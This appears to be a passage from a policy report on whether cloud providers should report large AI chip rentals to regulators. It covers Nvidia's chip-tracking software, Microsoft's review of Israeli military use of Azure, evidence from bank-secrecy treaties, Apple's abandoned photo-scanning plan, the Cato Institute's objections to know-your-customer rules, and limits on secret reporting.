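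Nvidia had tried a milder version of the software requirement in Southeast Asia. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, cloud providers there had to join Fleet Intelligence to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. This gives providers a commercial reason to comply even without the threat of a penalty.

At least one partner has responded as the decision rule would predict. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, told Martin (2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*) that the American rules were "another hurdle" for honest customers in Malaysia, but that his company would adopt the software if doing so helped its customers get approval for chips.

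Investors did not appear to expect much harm either. Moran (2026), in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs*, reports that shares in IREN and Nebius, two foreign providers that the requirement could affect, rose by about 9% after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors saw compliance as good for business, because share prices move for many reasons.

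Fleet Intelligence has limits as a way to monitor customers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that knowing where a chip is does not reveal who is using it. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small number compared with the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025. Nvidia had given no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, had disclosed no penalty for providers that fail to comply.

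The software reads telemetry from the servers and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. Similar readings can help distinguish training from serving, so Nvidia might one day be able to check what a provider reports about its customers' workloads. Nvidia has not announced plans to do so, and providers would have reason to object if their chip supplier began studying their customers.

According to Yeni Şafak's *Nvidia orders partners to cut China exposure*, the Financial Times reported a tougher condition that requires foreign cloud providers to do at least 51% of their business with non-Chinese customers. Nvidia has neither confirmed nor denied this. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* says that Nvidia introduced the condition in the summer, communicated it verbally through sales staff and regional managers, and applied it only to future contracts.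 A Singapore-based provider complained that it would struggle to find enough customers elsewhere and that strict enforcement would hurt its business.

The condition limits the Chinese share of a provider's business but not the amount. A provider with $200 million in Chinese revenue could keep all of it by earning about $208 million from other customers. If it then doubled its other business, it could double its Chinese business too. The BIS threshold, by contrast, is a fixed amount of computing power, no matter how many other customers the data centre has.

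Van Loo's *The New Gatekeepers* describes a wider trend in which regulators make firms police other companies by contract. These firms reserve the right to inspect their business partners and must put pressure on those that break the rules. Van Loo sees this as a promising tool for regulators with few resources, but warns that a poorly designed version gives private firms power without accountability. The warning fits a condition that salespeople pass on by word of mouth, because a provider that loses its chips has no written rule to consult and no obvious way to appeal.

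Nvidia loses a sale whenever it turns away a buyer. It has still done so under heavy American pressure over China. TechRadar reports that the company cut the number of Asian companies authorised to buy its AI chips by more than half in 2026. An unregistered European model on lawfully delivered chips creates no comparable legal risk for Nvidia, so it has little reason to ask a cloud provider for the model's registration number unless a government makes that a condition of selling the chips.

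## Client trust and confidentiality

AI developers keep some of their most valuable property on cloud providers' machines, and the large providers promise not to look at it. Requiring providers to report how much computing a customer uses would leave those promises mostly intact, but requiring them to inspect code or data would override the promises. Evidence from banking suggests that some clients with something to hide will move to places a reporting rule does not cover. Ordinary cloud customers may say in surveys that they would leave, but there is little sign that they do so in large numbers.

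### What clients entrust and what providers promise

A developer's most sensitive file is usually its finished weights. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. Anyone who copied them would get the product of a training run that may have cost millions of dollars. The provider's machines may also hold private training data and the questions that users type into a chatbot. Even the size and dates of a chip order could help a competitor guess when the developer will train its next model.

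Amazon Web Services (AWS) promises in its standard customer agreement, last updated on 1 June 2026, that it "will not access or use Your Content" except to provide its services or to comply with the law or "a binding order of a governmental body". It may disclose content to a government only to comply with the law or such an order. It also promises to tell the customer about any such legal requirement or order, unless doing so would be unlawful.

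AWS could therefore obey a reporting statute without breaking its contract, but it could not hand over customer content at an official's informal request. If legislators wanted secret reports on content, they would have to forbid AWS from giving customers the notice it has promised. The promise does not obviously cover chip-hour counts, which AWS produces itself rather than storing for the customer, so the contract gives the least protection to the information a regulator could most easily use.

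AWS can drop a customer more easily than it can disclose the customer's content. It may suspend an account immediately after giving notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use could expose AWS to liability. It may also terminate the agreement to comply with "requests of governmental entities", even without a binding order.

Terms vary by country and by customer. Western Cloud Data, which offers AWS services in the Chinese region of Ningxia, may disclose content to comply with mere "requests of governmental or regulatory authorities". Microsoft says it shares customers' data only when the customer authorises it or the law requires it. CoreWeave reserves the right, in its *Acceptable Use Policy*, to act against any content or use that it judges prohibited.

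The largest customers negotiate their own contracts, such as CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI. In its contract with Meta, CoreWeave agreed to treat any unauthorised disclosure of either company's confidential information as a security incident. A report required by statute would presumably be authorised, but a voluntary warning to a regulator might not be. A safe harbour could settle the question by protecting reports even where a contract promises confidentiality, as it does for American banks.

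### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military show how far a cloud provider can enforce its terms without reading a customer's content. In May 2025, after employee protests and press reports about the war in Gaza, Microsoft (2025) said it had found no evidence that Israel's defence ministry had broken its terms of service. It had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents and hired an outside firm to investigate further. It also said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers.

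On 6 August, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store phone calls intercepted from Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*, the newspaper identified the unit as Unit 8200, which gathers signals intelligence, and described a system that recorded millions of calls a day. Leaked documents referred to 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on servers in the Netherlands, though it was unclear how much of this belonged to Unit 8200.

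Microsoft's terms prohibit the mass surveillance of civilians. Nine days after the article appeared, the company announced a second review by the law firm Covington & Burling. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the reviewers had examined business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. They had not opened the ministry's content, because Microsoft does not access customers' content in this type of investigation.

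These records supported parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, but kept other contracts with it.

Such records can show how much storage a customer uses, but not what it holds. If an hour of compressed audio takes up 58 megabytes, 11,500 terabytes would hold about 200 million hours of calls. That is consistent with mass surveillance, but the same space could hold satellite images or backups. A bill for 7 million chip-hours is ambiguous in the same way.

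Microsoft made the connection only with outside help. Its first review had found no breach, and it described the August allegations as additional and precise. Smith thanked The Guardian and acknowledged that some of the newspaper's sources had "information we could not access" because of Microsoft's privacy commitments. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Shenzhen University's use of restricted chips on AWS also came to light only through Reuters journalists.

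Information from outside the cloud provider would be even more important for AI rules that customers can break without leaving a trace in billing records. An engineer at a developer may know that the company skipped a safety test, but the provider has no way to tell. A law could let an authority take a tip from the engineer and ask the provider to confirm the dates and the amount of computing from its own records, so the provider would not have to search the customer's files.

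A provider's local staff may know more about a customer than its head office does. In May 2026, Globes' *Microsoft Israel chief leaves amid ethical controversy* reported that the head of Microsoft's Israeli office had left after an investigation into whether local managers had been open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. Those managers handled sales to the ministry, so they were best placed to know how it used the systems and had a reason not to tell headquarters.

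The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026) reports that the inquiry ended in June 2026. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* promises stricter checks before the company signs national-security contracts, periodic reviews of how it applies its policies, and more guidance for employees. Microsoft had already given employees a way to raise concerns anonymously. Covington's findings had not changed since September. Nobody involved in the review had opened the ministry's content, and The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones* criticises the report for this omission.

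The criticism is fair, but Microsoft could stop providing a service without proving what was in the files. It gave the ministry a chance to show that its use complied with the terms, and it could act on less evidence than a court would require. A regulator seeking to fine a developer would need to prove more.

Disabling the services probably did not stop the surveillance. An Israeli security official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by SecurityWeek, that Microsoft's decision caused "no damage to the operational capabilities" of the military. The official had an interest in saying so. But Microsoft declined to explain how it would prevent the military from moving the work to its hundreds of other Azure subscriptions, and The Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 planned to transfer the data to AWS.

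### Whether clients leave

According to JNS's *Microsoft said to probe Israel office's defense ties*, the Israeli ministry had moved some defence systems from Microsoft to Amazon and Google by May 2026 and was expected to renew its Microsoft contracts on a smaller scale. The case is poor evidence of how clients respond to reporting, because Microsoft had cut off services without reporting the ministry to an authority.

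Banking offers a better test. In 2009, the G20 countries threatened tax havens with sanctions, and the havens signed more than 300 treaties by the end of the year in which they agreed to share bank information on request. Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, used confidential figures from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks, to see what happened to the deposits. They knew how much the residents of each country held in each of 13 havens, quarter by quarter, from late 2003 to mid-2011. Their basic equation was:

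log(deposits) = effect of the pair of countries + effect of the quarter + β × treaty

Here "treaty" is 1 once the two countries have an agreement and 0 before. The first two terms remove lasting differences between pairs, such as distance, and events that affected everyone, such as the financial crisis. Johannesen and Zucman estimated β at −0.1156, and e^(−0.1156) is about 0.89, so a treaty between France and Switzerland would reduce French deposits in Switzerland by about 11%. Many deposits belong to companies that have nothing to fear from such a treaty. If tax evaders owned half the money, their deposits would fall by about 22%.

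Much of the money appears to have gone to other havens. Each additional treaty France signed was associated with a rise of about 1.2% in French deposits in havens that had no treaty with France, and with no rise in havens that had one. Between 2007 and 2011, deposits grew by 60% in Cyprus, which signed two treaties that met international standards, and fell by 15% in Guernsey, which signed 19. The total held in havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion, and Johannesen and Zucman found no significant return of funds to depositors' home countries.

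The evidence that money moved is weaker than the evidence for the 11% fall, and it disappears when Johannesen and Zucman allow for changes in each haven and each home country from year to year. The treaties were also weak, because a government could ask only about a named taxpayer whom it already had reason to suspect. The United States made 894 requests in five years, although a single Swiss bank had admitted to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. The small risk of being caught may explain why most evaders left their money where it was.

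Later agreements made banks report foreign customers' accounts automatically. Casi, Spengel and Stage found in 2020 that this cut cross-border deposits in tax havens by 11.5%, and that some of the money seemed to move to the United States, which had not joined. In both cases, reporting threatened trust most among customers who were hiding income, and a country outside the system gained some of their business.

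An AI developer cannot move as easily as a depositor, because it would have to find available chips, copy its data, and adapt its software. But the customers most willing to do this might be the ones a regulator most wants to find. Johannesen and Zucman recommend a comprehensive agreement among many countries for this reason, and the same argument applies to cloud providers.

No published study appears to have measured how cloud customers respond to a reporting duty. The closest precedent began in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies were obtaining data from large technology companies. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed its members that summer. Of the roughly 200 respondents outside the United States, 10% said they had cancelled a project with an American provider and 56% said they were less likely to use one. But AWS's revenue rose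 from about $3 billion in 2013 to $12 billion in 2016. It might have grown faster without the revelations, though any business lost to distrust was small compared with the growth in demand.

European customers have shown the same gap between opinion and behaviour. Since 2018, the CLOUD Act has allowed American authorities to demand data that American providers store abroad. Microsoft has tried to reassure European customers by saying it has never given an EU public-sector customer's data to any government, but in June 2025 a lawyer for its French subsidiary told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee this would never happen. Later that year, the consultancy Gartner reported that 61% of the technology managers it surveyed in Western Europe expected geopolitics to make them rely more on local providers.

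European customers had not yet shifted their spending to local providers. Synergy Research Group, a market-research firm, put European providers' share of the European cloud market at 29% in 2017 and at about 15% from 2022 to 2024. Price and choice evidently mattered more to most customers than the provider's nationality. Customers may also fear a sudden loss of service more than a report to a regulator, so even a shift towards local providers would be weak evidence of how they would react to a duty to report chip-hours.

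### Lawyers and photographs

The law protects some professional relationships so strongly that even the client's name is confidential. A 2018 EU directive requires advisers to report certain cross-border tax arrangements to the tax authorities. Countries could exempt lawyers bound by professional secrecy, but an exempted lawyer had to notify the other advisers involved that they now had to report.

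Belgian lawyers challenged the duty to notify a client's other advisers. In Orde van Vlaamse Balies (2022), the EU's Court of Justice held that the duty violated the right to respect for communications between lawyers and their clients. The notice would tell the other advisers that the client had consulted the lawyer, and they would then pass the lawyer's identity to the tax authorities. The court thought this unnecessary, because the other advisers and the client already had their own duties to report.

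A cloud provider could not claim the same protection. The court relied on the special role of lawyers in a democratic society, and in 2024 it refused to extend the ruling to other tax advisers. The court's reasoning about necessity is more relevant. A developer that has notified the European Commission has already supplied most of what its cloud provider would report, so the case for a detailed second report is weaker than it is for a developer that has not notified it.

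In August 2021, Apple announced a plan, which it later abandoned, for software on its phones to compare photos with fingerprints of known child abuse images before uploading the photos to iCloud. Apple would learn of the matches only after an account had about 30 of them, and an employee would then check the images before the company filed a report. Apple estimated that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account was less than one in a trillion per year.

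More than 90 civil-society groups objected to Apple's plan, fearing that governments would force the company to add other images to the list, such as those of political protests. Apple paused the plan after a month and dropped it in December 2022, later explaining that scanning for one kind of content could open the way to broader surveillance. Nobody knows how many customers would have left. The plan had a narrow target, a high threshold and human review, but it failed because users had to trust Apple and governments to keep it narrow.

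A count of chip-hours is harder to repurpose because it contains none of the customer's content. A classifier that reads telemetry is more like Apple's software, because a provider that uses it to detect AI training could retrain it to recognise other kinds of workload.

### The Cato Institute's objections

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, has published a general case against know-your-customer (KYC) requirements for AI. Cato restates the argument for KYC as eight premises and disputes all but the first. Its hypothetical example is an AI laboratory that must question and monitor business customers who use its models for cybersecurity. Several of the objections are weaker when applied to a cloud provider that rents out chips.

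1. Americans are generally free to trade and to decide what records to keep. Supporters of KYC accept this too, so they have to justify each exception.

2. Certain transactions carry a higher risk of crime. Cato answers that no clear line separates risky cybersecurity work from routine work, and that a broad rule would discourage companies from defending against attacks. Egan and Heim avoid this problem by starting with the amount of computing. The line is then clear, though it is a crude measure of danger.

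3. Other remedies are inadequate. Cato would first try higher penalties, better-funded investigators and better security practices, and says that nobody has tested these rigorously enough to justify KYC. This is persuasive for hacking, where a victim often notices the attack. A higher penalty does less about a developer that nobody knows exists, and Heim and colleagues wanted providers' records precisely because governments depend on what developers choose to disclose.

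4. Officials need to know more about customers to enforce the law. Cato points to banking, where it cites $59 billion in yearly costs, 28 million reports and only 275 investigations by the tax agency. That is over $200 million per investigation, but the comparison leaves out other agencies and the many investigators who search the reports after they have a suspect. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a defence think tank, responds that providers' present knowledge of their customers is informal and no substitute for verified records.

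5. Firms can detect the relevant transactions precisely. In Cato's example, a security tester working for a hospital and a member of a ransomware gang type the same request, and only the honest one tells the truth about it. Criminals can also spread their work over several accounts or run open-weight models on their own machines. A provider can count chip-hours without judging anyone's motives, but a customer can still divide a training run. Seferis and Fist would respond by pooling providers' records, which creates a larger store of confidential data.

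6. Firms will not collect or misuse unnecessary information. Cato warns that descriptions of customers' security work would give a thief a map of their weaknesses, and that researchers would stop asking legitimate questions. Issues in Science and Technology carries the reply that KYC would show the government who the customers are without revealing their private content. That is true of an identity check, but some KYC proposals also include monitoring of use.

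7. Detection will lead to enforcement. Cato doubts that agencies short of money and staff would pursue foreign offenders, and expects them to concentrate on start-ups instead. They could handle a few hundred reports on very large rentals more easily than millions of reports on ordinary customers, though an offender abroad would remain hard to reach.

8. Enforcement will serve the common interest. Cato fears that the burden would protect large AI companies from smaller competitors and quietly turn private firms into agents of the state. A high threshold would exempt most small customers and providers, though large providers would still find the fixed costs easier to bear.

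Cato accepts KYC in limited cases, such as when a laboratory gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems. Its disagreement with supporters is therefore partly about how widely KYC should apply. Its objections are stronger against a duty to infer customers' intentions from their activity than against a duty to identify the few customers that rent tens of thousands of chips.

The supporters' comparison with banking is also less reassuring than they suggest. *Closing the Remote Access Loop* maintains that flagging suspicious activity does not amount to surveillance of customers' finances, but many customers would call it surveillance. A suspicious activity report describes what a customer did with her money and why it looked wrong, and she never learns of it.

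### Secret and disclosed reports

American banks must keep their suspicious activity reports secret so that suspects do not destroy evidence or move their money. Similarly, if an AI developer learned that its cloud provider had reported it, it could delete its training logs, though not the provider's billing records. It could also copy 140 gigabytes of model weights to another site in about two minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

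Secrecy harms honest customers, since a developer that has filed its notice under another company name cannot correct the mistake if it does not know about the report. And if providers may never tell anyone about a report, every customer has to wonder whether it has been reported.

Whether a provider tells a customer about a report should depend on the kind of report. A start-up that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days can calculate its own chip-hours and tell whether a rule based on that total applies to it, so keeping the report secret would conceal nothing from it. The provider could send the customer a copy and give it, say, ten days to dispute the figures. Secrecy is easier to justify when a customer is suspected of deliberately hiding a run, but even then the law could require the provider to tell the customer after a fixed period unless a judge extended it.

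Providers have fought for the right to give such notice. In 2016, Microsoft sued the US Justice Department over court orders that stopped it from telling customers when investigators had obtained their data. It had received 2,576 of these orders in 18 months, and 1,752 had no end date. Microsoft dropped the case in 2017 after the department told prosecutors to limit most orders to a year. The company evidently thought permanent secrecy would damage customers' trust more than the disclosures themselves.

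### Limits on what the government receives

Lu wants reports to contain only objective facts about use. For a large training run, these could be the customer's name, its registration number, the dates and the total chip-hours. Even these facts could help a competitor, so the report could give a range, such as 5 to 10 million H100-hours, instead of an exact figure. The authority could then ask for more detail only if the developer's own notice did not match the report.

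A high threshold protects trust by exempting most customers from reporting. In the earlier example, only 60 of a provider's 10,000 rentals were large enough to reach 10^25 FLOP. If the law required reports on those 60 alone, the provider could truthfully tell the customers behind the other 9,940 that it sends the authority nothing about their rentals. Customers would have less reason to rely on that assurance if legislators could easily lower the threshold later, so the law might require a public review before any change.

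Customers also have reason to care who else can read a report after the AI regulator receives it. A developer might accept a report to the regulator but object if the tax agency, immigration officials or a state-backed competitor could read it. The law could limit use of the information to enforcing the AI rules, exempt it from public-records requests, and require a log of every official who opens a report.

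Such restrictions can fail when an administration wants the data. American law strictly limits how the tax agency may share taxpayer information. In 2025 the agency nevertheless gave immigration authorities the addresses of about 47,000 people, which a federal judge ruled unlawful that November. Taxpayers can sue over unlawful disclosures, and cloud customers would need a similar right. Including little in the report that another agency would want would also make it safer.
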